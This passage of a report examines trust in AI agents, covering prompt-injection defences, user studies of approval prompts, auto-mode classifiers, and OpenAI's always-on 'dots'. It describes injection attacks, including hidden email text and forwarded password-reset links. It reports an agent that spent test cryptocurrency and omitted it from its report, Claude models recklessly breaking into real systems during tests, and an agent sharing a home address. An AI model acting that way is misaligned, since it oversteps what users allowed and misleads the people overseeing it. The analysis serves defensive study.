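Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs. Many real agents already stop for approval before any consequential action, but researchers have compared a secure agent that is never allowed to ask for approval with an undefended one that acts as if every action had been approved. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting how many approvals an agent needs over the tasks it completes, and what share of tasks it can complete with no more than a given number of approvals.

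The table gives their results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Prudentia, their own agent, builds on FIDES and takes the security policies into account when planning.

| Agent | Approvals needed across the benchmark | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
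| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

On this measure the guarantee makes the agent more convenient. The software lets some actions through because it can verify that they comply with the policy, whereas an agent without labels has to ask about all of them. The results were slightly more mixed with another model, o4-mini, where Prudentia needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

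Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the tasks were easy for this design, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and it could do both without reading what strangers had written.

Counting interruptions is sensible because users care about them, but no one was interrupted in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would allow the good ones and refuse the bad ones. They therefore measured how often the agent would ask for approval, but the system's security still depends on how people answer.

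Prudentia can save approvals by asking the user to endorse an email as trustworthy and then following its instructions without asking again. A to-do list of ten items then needs one approval instead of ten, but that one answer matters more. If the email contains invisible text, the user has endorsed instructions they can't see. A prompt about a specific action, such as sending the tax papers to an unfamiliar address, at least shows the user what could go wrong.

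### Wrong actions that the limits permit

None of these systems checks whether the agent is doing its job well. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes the model makes without an attacker. If the agent tells Bob that the meeting is at three when it is at two, every label is still correct, so the system lets the reminder through.

Some attacks can also succeed without breaking the system's rules. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, hidden text makes the agent omit an urgent deadline from a summary. CaMeL could keep the tax papers from leaving and still produce that summary, because the second model reads the hostile email and the summary goes only to the user, who is allowed to see it. A proof that data can't reach a stranger doesn't guarantee that the information the user receives is accurate.

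The fake invoice that Barracuda found falls in between. The new account number comes from an untrusted email, so a policy that covers payments would make the software ask the user before using it. But the user wanted to pay an invoice and expects to approve a payment. A rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has saved would stop the theft even if the user approved the payment, as long as the agent couldn't save new accounts itself.

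A cap on the amount the agent can send also works, because it lowers the expected loss in the delegation rule. In the invented example of the bank transfer, attacks accounted for $8 of the $10 expected loss, because one successful attack cost $8,000. If the bank's own software prevents the agent from sending more than $200 to a new payee, the attack term becomes 5% × 2% × $200, or 20 cents. The total falls to $2.20, which is less than the $5 benefit, so the transfer is now worth delegating. The cap doesn't make the agent harder to fool, and the user has to pay larger invoices to new suppliers by hand.

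Relying on the model's judgment means predicting how it will respond to text that someone may not have written yet. The prediction can be good, but it becomes less reliable with every extra attempt to manipulate the model. A limit enforced by software doesn't weaken in this way. If the software blocks the agent from emailing attachments, the hundredth attempt to make it email one fails for the same reason as the first.

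Limits can have bugs, as Check Point showed, and can be badly chosen, so the user still has to trust the people who wrote the software and set the policy. That trust is easier to justify than trust in a model, because an outsider can read a rule and test whether the software enforces it, while nobody can yet inspect a model and predict what it will do with every possible email. The user with the mailbox could let an agent sort everything while software stops it from deleting messages or sending anything from the tax folder. The user would still rely on the agent to decide which messages are urgent.

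## What users' trust follows: experiments, surveys and approval prompts

CaMeL, Prudentia and 1Password rely on the user to refuse a bad request, but experiments with real people suggest that users often don't. Users trust an agent more when it finishes their tasks and less when it does something irreversible without asking. They learn little from either experience about how the agent would behave under attack.

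### Twenty students and five tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. The tasks differed in privacy, how much an error would matter, and whether the student could undo the result. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, three of which appear here.

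| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

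OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the work but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission. A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file without telling them.

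High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. A mistake in the submission check could have led the student to hand in the wrong version of a graded assignment, but the agent only gave advice and the student made the final decision. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. They concede that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't show which differences mattered. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so part of the drop in trust may reflect weaker work. Weaker work would not easily explain the 4.65 rating for wanting to be asked, which is close to the top of the scale.

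The study has other limits. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. The researchers also chose the tasks, so the ratings show more about how students felt about work they had delegated than about what they would delegate at home. When asked afterwards what they would delegate at home, nine students said they would keep the agent to low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many daily tasks.

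The students' instinct is a fairly good security policy: let the agent read freely, but require a preview before it sends anything. In OpenAI's terms, reading a folder exposes the agent to sources and sending an email is a sink. The preview therefore puts the checkpoint in the right place, though it only helps if the user reads it.

### Finished tasks and plausible plans

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied a browser add-on that hides private information on web pages from an agent. For the most sensitive kinds, such as financial details, the add-on pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. Fourteen people compared the full add-on with a version that notified them but gave them no control, and with a version that did neither. Trust ratings differed between the versions, and 13 of the 14 preferred the full add-on for their own use. Notification without control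 frustrated people, and one participant said it would almost be better not to be told at all.

In the interviews, however, trust depended most on whether the agent got the job done. One participant described their trust as "positively correlated with the extent to which it completes my tasks". This is weak evidence that success causes trust, because it comes from 14 people describing themselves and the experiment didn't vary how well the agent worked.

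The add-on also shows that users can feel more protected than they are. Participants rated the full version as clearly better at protecting their personal information. In a separate technical test, the model that finds private information averaged 75.4% accuracy, with a perfect score on financial information but only 72.5% on identity documents and numbers. Users could click on anything the model had missed, but Zhang and colleagues rarely saw them do so.

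Judging an agent by its results makes sense if the user can tell good results from bad ones. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with agents that write a plan and then carry it out. According to Pochampally and colleagues' summary of the experiment, users easily misjudged an agent whose plan seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Showing people the plan is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because language models are very good at writing plausible plans.

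*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 36 people programming with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. People readily found the defects that caused visible failures, but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user described how this happens: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

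The defects in that study had no attacker behind them. But a competent attacker would make sure that theirs was the silent kind.

### Who notices a hijacked agent

The most direct test of this is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. In another, a malicious email made a mail agent steal information and then delete the evidence. The researchers presented these as ordinary tasks so that participants wouldn't be looking for an attack.

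Li and colleagues reported that 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified one, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts often did worse than other people, apparently because they focused on whether the agent's process looked right and paid less attention to its content. Habitually sceptical people did better and trusted AI somewhat less.

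The 8.6% depends partly on how well the researchers hid their attacks, so it isn't a fixed property of people. Better warnings might raise it, but Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made users trust the agent more, because users took them as a sign of openness. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are quick to verify.

They also suggest using their platform for training, and report that over 90% of deceived users said they had become more cautious. But similar lessons made little difference in the hospital phishing study, which is a reason to doubt that this caution would protect users for long.

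### How approving becomes a habit

An approval prompt is meant to draw the user's attention when a decision matters, but users tend to respond less and less to prompts that keep appearing without consequences. This is called habituation. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a careful review takes 15 seconds. The user would spend more than four hours reviewing requests for each dangerous one. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 999 times out of 1,000, and would learn from experience that reading the requests is a waste of time.

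Most of the data on real approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so the rate doesn't prove that users trust the agent either.

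Many users stop answering prompts altogether. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily. Some of the increase may be selection, because people who dislike the agent presumably quit long before their 750th session.

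The same users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic thinks this shows they were still supervising, but in a different way, which is probably right for ordinary mistakes. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much, and they would see none of these problems in a well-hidden attack.

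Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Such prompts also make fatigue worse, because users gain little from studying them.

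Anthropic has measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

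Habituation can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it less easily explains why about 83% approved the command early on, when they had seen few prompts. Perhaps they didn't understand the command or assumed the agent had a good reason for it. They also had little to lose in a test environment, and developers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

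### An automated check and fewer questions

Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. Auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier instead of asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, so it now affects people who have never programmed.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did equally well late in a session. By Anthropic's figures, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. On this evidence, asking people to approve every action adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

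Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports less favourable results. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. It had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic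 admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

This concession is fair, but the experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, and that even fewer still do after their fiftieth prompt.

An agent with an automated check can still ask the user a few important questions. The students' reactions suggest that these should be about actions that are irreversible and affect other people. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its developer platform appeared to be irreversible. Claude made that classification, and nearly half the actions were software engineering, so the share could be quite different for an agent that handles email. But if it is anywhere near that low, an agent could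 ask about every irreversible action without bothering the user too often.

People seem to think harder about some approval requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably mean that the user preferred a different approach, not that the plan was dangerous. Still, they show that people will read a request and push back when they understand what they are deciding.

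The wording of an approval prompt affects security as well as convenience. If a hijacked agent writes its own request, it can describe a theft as a routine backup. Anthropic guards its classifier against this by withholding the agent's explanations, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions. Approval prompts should follow the same principle. Before an email goes out, ordinary software should show the user the actual recipient and attachments, and perhaps note if the user has never written to that address.

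For the user with the mailbox, the agent would then file newsletters without asking and show a preview before writing to anyone new. A preview alone is probably not enough to protect the tax papers. Even the fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so users may still answer rare, well-written questions carelessly. A software rule that blocks the agent from sending anything in the tax folder doesn't depend on the user's attention.

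### What the surveys asked

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries online in January 2026. Its report, *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), found that 74% of people would trust an AI agent more than their best friend "to make a purchase on their behalf". In June 2026, *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) cited the figure without mentioning purchases, reporting that 74% of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend.

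So the comparison was about shopping. A person might prefer the agent because their friend has odd taste or no patience for comparing prices, and still tell the friend things they would never type into a computer. The comparison also doesn't show how much people trust either one. In the same survey, 32% would let an agent choose a purchase within limits they had set if they could approve it before payment, and only 9% were open to letting it buy things autonomously. So at least 65% of respondents, the 74% minus that 9%, would trust the agent over their friend but not let it shop alone.

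Survey respondents express much more caution when asked directly about money. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a November survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. In that survey, 68% said they use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, though some may have been thinking of chatbots that only answer questions. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had asked for, and only 15% would share financial information with an agent.

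*Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money* (Randall, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,000 American adults by FIS, which makes technology for banks, and the research firm Kantar. Respondents' comfort with an AI assistant depended on the task. While 57% were comfortable with it flagging or freezing a suspicious charge without asking first, and 55% with it paying a recurring bill they had already approved, only 47% were comfortable with it sending money to someone and 40% with it applying for a loan or credit card. The differences by age were larger, with 61% of millennials saying they were ready to hand over day-to-day money management, compared with 3% of people aged 70 or older.

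Each sponsor's findings suit its business. Accenture, which advises companies on selling through AI agents, found eager shoppers, while SEON found people worried about fraud. The numbers may still be right, but the sponsors' interests probably influenced which questions they asked and which answers they put first.

Respondents to the two American surveys gave similar answers about what would make them trust agents more. In SEON's survey, half chose human support if something went wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. In the FIS survey, 58% chose a refund guarantee and 56% a human who could review and override decisions. Most of these measures limit the harm from a failure without making one less likely. Under the delegation rule, that is a good reason to delegate more, at least where money can make up for the loss.

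People may also be counting on protection they don't have. Among those with an opinion in SEON's survey, 65% said the company behind an AI agent should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction the agent completed, and 14% said the user should. But Anthropic, for example, puts that responsibility on the users of its browser extension.

What people say about trust is also a poor guide to how they supervise an agent. The 20 students gave "prefer to approve important actions" an average of 4.60 out of 5, but 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which are among the most powerful things it can do. These are different people using different products, so the contrast is only suggestive. The study by Li and colleagues is better evidence, because the same participants expressed confidence and then missed the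 attack. In SEON's survey, 43% doubted that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate, and they were probably more realistic than the rest.

### What a good record shows

An agent that works well every day gives its user good evidence of competence and almost no evidence of security. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how large the difference is. For two rival explanations of the same record,

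new odds = old odds × (chance of the record under the first explanation ÷ chance of it under the second)

A few weeks of use are enough for a user to tell a very competent agent from a less competent one. If the user initially thinks their agent is equally likely to get 99% or only 80% of tasks right, then after 20 tasks without a mistake the odds are about 71 to 1 in favour of 99%.

Now suppose the agent is either secure, so that 0.1% of attacks succeed, or insecure, so that 50% do, and the user again starts from even odds. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, a secure agent will almost certainly get through 300 tasks without a successful attack, but an insecure one will also do so 86% of the time. After 300 clean tasks, the user should be only 54% confident that the agent is secure.

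Even that assumes the user would notice every successful attack. If the user noticed only 8.6% of them, matching the share of participants who perceived an attack in the experiment by Li and colleagues, their confidence should rise from 50% to 50.3%. The attack rates here are invented, but other plausible figures lead to much the same conclusion as long as attacks are rare or well hidden.

The same 300 tasks would feel like an excellent record, and a user might respond by turning off the approval prompts and connecting a bank account. The agent would be no easier to hijack than before, but a hijacking would do more damage. Even a sensible user could overtrust the agent in this way, by treating real evidence of its ability as evidence that it can resist hijacking.

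An agent's ability is too weak a guide to its security to rely on with anything valuable. The two may go together to some extent, since a company that builds a capable agent probably has good security engineers too, and Anthropic's newer models have generally been harder to hijack. But without safeguards, Mythos 5 was far worse than Opus 5 at resisting hijacking in the browser, even though Anthropic made both.

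Deliberate attacks are far more informative than ordinary use. In the example above, an insecure agent falls for half of all attacks, so each one that the agent resists roughly doubles the odds that it is secure. Resisting ten in a row would raise those odds to about 1,000 to 1, while 300 ordinary tasks raised them to less than 1.2 to 1. This calculation assumes the ten attacks are independent and as good as a criminal's, but Anthropic's results show that attacks on similar tasks tend to fail or succeed together. Few users could write ten such attacks, so most have to rely on tests that someone else has run.

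## OpenAI's dots and the trust that always-on agents require

Dots are AI agents that keep working between conversations and can start tasks nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of 29 September 2026, calls them "always-on agents". At launch, each dot ran on the model GPT-6 Astra and had its own computer and browser in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Each dot could also connect to more than 4,000 apps.

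The user sets goals, and the dot looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user agrees. In that announcement, on 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and said they were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, where administrators originally had to enable them.

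At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people could delegate ambitious work to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. With Atlas, OpenAI had presented the trusted colleague as a goal, but Altman was describing a product already on sale. His comparison is mainly about ability, but most people also choose a chief of staff for discretion.

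### The safeguards around a dot

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

The workspace is a computer that OpenAI runs, so a dot doesn't start with access to the files on the user's laptop or the accounts open in their browser. That is an improvement on Atlas, whose agent worked in a browser where the user was often already signed in to a bank. But users can give a dot access to their laptop, and a separate computer doesn't protect a mailbox the user has connected. The dot can then reach both the stranger's email and the tax papers.

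Custom Rules let users set preferences for what a dot does on its own. If software enforces a rule, it still holds after the dot is hijacked, but if only the model enforces it, it could fail as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did. The "Always ask" browser setting is easier to judge. It makes a dot request permission before opening each new site, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI advises against the "Always allow" setting.

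The clearest limit applies to unprompted research. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes how dots review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. OpenAI says this research uses read-only tools, which can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. An email that hijacks a dot at this stage can get it to read the tax papers, but the dot has no obvious way to send them.

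The harm could occur when a dot acts on its research, and any such action goes through the separate check. For example, Barracuda's fake invoice might lead a dot to suggest paying a supplier at the thief's account number, and the suggestion would look helpful. Unprompted actions are also harder to check than requested ones. When a dot starts a task itself, a classifier may have no request to compare the action with, only a general goal that a great many actions fit, such as saving money.

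OpenAI reserves the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, for the user. It also says that a dot is designed to ask before making a payment or a booking. The limit on transfers is valuable because it prevents the largest loss in the delegation example. The limit on passwords is weaker than it looks if the dot can read email, since many sites let anyone who controls a mailbox reset the password. *Agentic Email* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, repeats an example from Willison in which an attacker asks an agent to forward the user's password-reset emails and then delete them. The attacker can then use the forwarded links to change the passwords without the agent changing any itself.

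### What one sign-in approval permits

Since 2 December, dots have also been able to use saved logins to sign in to "supported websites" with the user's approval, according to OpenAI's release notes for that day, quoted by Xcelcor. The login can come from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on a phone. With 1Password, OpenAI says the password never reaches the model.

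The dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The user approves the login once, and later visits need no new approval unless the dot attempts an action that has its own check. Websites decide how long a session lasts, and some keep people signed in for weeks. If a session lasts 30 days and the dot visits four times a day, one approval covers 120 visits. By comparison, when a user approves a login for Claude, 1Password's browser extension discards that login within nine hours.

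A user who approves a login is probably thinking of the task at hand, such as checking a phone bill. But the approval also covers the dot's visits next week, after it has read hundreds of new emails. Users can sign a dot out by clearing its cookies in the settings. Signing it out after every task would restore something close to one approval per task, but it would also stop the dot from monitoring the account, which is the main reason to have a dot.

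### More exposure and less supervision

The email in the resignation-letter attack on Atlas had no effect until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. An agent that checks the mailbox on a schedule can read the same email within hours, without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow instructions doesn't help much here, because the agent chooses its own tasks.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 items an agent reads contains an injection, and that 1% of injections succeed. By the formula for repeated attempts, an agent that reads ten items a day on request has about a 0.4% chance of being successfully attacked in a year. An agent that reads 500 emails, documents and web pages a day has about a 17% chance, even though the two resist injections equally well, because it reads 50 times as much. These figures are invented and probably overstate the difference, because many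 injections will be copies of an attack the agent already resists, and some that succeed will be harmless because the agent is only doing read-only research.

Connecting more accounts can raise the risk faster than users expect. Suppose each account receives the same number of attacks and holds data of the same value, and an attack through any account can reach all the others. With n accounts, there are n times as many attacks, and each can expose n times as much data, so the expected loss is n² times that of a single account. Ten accounts would therefore carry 100 times the risk of one. Giving each account its own dot would reduce this to ten times, provided that nothing passed between the dots.

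Memory makes that separation doubtful, because OpenAI says a dot and ChatGPT share memories. Memory can also prolong the effects of an attack, as with the fake bank's phone number that worried Roesner and Kohlbrenner. OpenAI says in its help pages that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", so someone who suspected that an attack had left a false memory couldn't look for it. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops the sharing but doesn't delete what the dot already has.

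OpenAI asked Atlas users to watch the agent on sensitive sites, but nobody can watch an agent that works all night. Dots instead have an Activity view that lists each step they took, and Xcelcor recommends opening it once a week. If a dot takes 50 steps a day, the user would have 350 to review. At 15 seconds each, that would take almost an hour and a half, and few people would keep doing it. Users who review weekly would also find a mistake three and a half days late on average, which may be soon enough to cancel a hotel booking but is too late to recover tax papers.

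### Muse and the home address

Meta's rival agent, Muse, has already caused a problem of this kind, apparently without any attacker. TechSpot reported that the agent gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over.

Sellers often give buyers their address, so an automated check might classify this as a normal part of a sale. But the user may have wanted to meet in a car park, and can't take the address back. Sharing an address is neither a payment nor a password change, so a dot in the same position would depend on the separate check or on a rule the user had thought to write.

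In an internal experiment, Meta also used human contractors to handle calls for Muse. One contractor made a racist remark during a call. Meta rolled the experiment back after employees raised privacy concerns. A user deciding whether to trust an agent with private information needs to know who else will hear it.

Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly. It is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon presumably also has commercial reasons for wanting customers to visit the site themselves. But its complaint matters for security, because a shop that can't tell an agent from its owner can't give the agent a lower spending limit.

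These incidents don't show that Muse is less safe than dots. The two products have different users doing different things, and a few news stories aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for either.

### Overreach and honest reports

The day before it launched dots, OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about its behaviour in testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

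Always-on agents are useful in large part because they persist. A dot that gives up after one unhelpful reply from customer service won't get the $300 back. But a persistent agent can also cross a limit that its user thought was too obvious to mention. The delay shows that a more capable model can be more prone to overreach, and that OpenAI was willing to hold one back for that reason. It isn't direct evidence against dots, which launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

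An agent can also overreach and then fail to mention it. In October, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that an OpenAI research agent had spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The omission is more worrying than the spending, because users of an always-on agent learn about most of its work from the agent itself.

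Ordinary use is good evidence of an agent's competence only if the user hears about its failures. Suppose a careful agent oversteps in 1% of its tasks and a careless one in 10%, and the user starts with even odds on which one they have. If both agents report every overstep, 50 reports without one raise the odds to 117 to 1 in favour of the careful agent. If both report only one overstep in ten, the same 50 reports raise the odds to only about 1.6 to 1. If both report none, the odds stay even, and the user can't learn from experience how far to trust the agent.

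An omission can mislead the user even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Any summary of a long job leaves most of it out, and a model may misjudge what the user would want to know.

Users therefore need a record that the agent doesn't write. A bank statement is one, at least for spending. The Activity view could be another if ordinary software compiles it from the dot's actions, but if the model writes it, it would have the same weakness as the model's other reports.

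### Break-ins during tests

AI models also entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases involving Claude. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

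OpenAI has had incidents of its own. Its *Security* page lists two posts from August, one on outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and one on an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

None of this measures the risk of using a dot. The Claude models were doing hacking exercises, while a dot might be watching for price drops. A consumer product also has approvals and reserved actions that there is little reason to include in a hacking test. And four break-ins would be much more alarming in 1,000 runs than in ten million, so the count means little without the number of runs.

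This kind of mistake is still relevant to consumers. The models kept relying on what the testers had told them about their situation after the evidence contradicted it. An always-on agent could easily do something similar, since its instructions may be weeks old. A user might tell a dot to book viewings for any suitable apartment and then sign a lease without telling it. A good assistant would notice the lease in the user's email and stop, but a recklessly persistent one would keep booking.

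### OpenClaw and OpenAI's own precautions

Early in 2026, before dots existed, many people gave OpenClaw wide access to their accounts. It was open-source software, so users had to supply most of the security themselves. *Agentic Email*, posted that February, describes the same practice without naming OpenClaw. Some "very senior and powerful people" were setting up agents that read all their email and answered some of it without asking.

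The deletion of 200 of Yue's emails is a documented loss from this period that involved no attacker. *Agentic Email* reported hearing of no major breach by mid-February but warned that users might have a false sense of security.

OpenAI is much stricter with agents inside the company. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach), automatic review, agent identity and monitoring among its controls.

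*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls on the company's coding agent in more detail. The sandbox determines where Codex can write files and whether it can reach the network. Codex can contact expected sites, can't contact blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's settings also restrict Codex's web searches to stored copies of pages, much as Lockdown Mode does. Employees can't override the requirements that administrators set.

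When Codex needs approval to act outside the sandbox, a second AI model can review the request in place of the user. This reviewer is given the planned action and the recent context, and it can approve even a high-risk action if it finds that the user has given enough authorisation. Whether the user has done so is difficult to judge, and errors on this question caused most of the cases in which Anthropic's classifier missed real overreach.

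Codex also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of its actions, and the network connections that the software allowed or blocked. If a security alert goes off, another AI system examines the logs and gives its analysis to OpenAI's security team, which has to distinguish expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats.

A dot's owner gets a weaker version of these protections. They have a separate workspace and an activity list, but they can choose "Always allow", and no security team reads the list for them. Some of the difference is reasonable, since OpenAI has more to lose than a household does. But OpenAI knows these agents best and doesn't give Codex open-ended network access, which suggests that users should limit a dot's access too.

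### Whether to use one now

In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, published in October 2026, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love to have this kind of help. But he doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email, bank details or health records, because someone could take advantage of the agents or the agents could go beyond their instructions. He believes the companies rushed these products to market without enough security, and he advises people to be discreet about what they share. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

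The best argument for using a dot now is that it can find benefits its user would never have looked for. In the delegation rule, the benefit was the time saved on a task the user already had in mind. A $300 refund the user would otherwise have missed is worth much more. Many of these benefits don't require access to sensitive accounts. A dot can watch apartment listings without access to a mailbox, and the user can tell it what they paid for the TV.

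A dot keeps its access to an account between tasks, so users should compare a month's likely benefit with a month's expected loss. That loss includes the risk from nights when the dot reads the mail but finds nothing useful. For listings and prices, the benefit will often outweigh the loss. Kovetz's caution seems right for a full mailbox, because OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but "do not eliminate it", and the company hasn't shown that the remaining risk is small enough for tax papers.

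*Agentic Email* describes someone who gets help with email more safely, by giving an agent read-only access to their messages and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies and proposed actions in a plain-text file, where an attacker can't hide instructions in the formatting, and a person reviews them. This agent couldn't file the newsletters or answer anyone by itself, but it could still point out a forgotten invoice and draft the email for its owner to send.

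## Web security seals and how people responded to them

Most people who use an AI agent will never read a system card, so they need a label that sums up someone else's checks. Websites have carried such labels since the 1990s. Researchers have measured how people reacted to them and, in one case, whether the labelled sites were any safer.

### A company's name in the address bar

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a digital file issued by a company called a certificate authority. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the web address. For an extended-validation certificate, it also confirms that a registered business is behind the address, which costs more and takes days or weeks. Browsers used to display the business's name beside the address, so customers would see "PayPal, Inc." on PayPal's real site but not on a perfect copy.

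This protects people only if they notice when the name is missing. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether Chrome users do. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the names from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and kept them for another 1%, which gave the researchers data from millions of browsers in each group.

| On sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
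|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details accepted per 100 suggestions | 55.52 | 55.91 |
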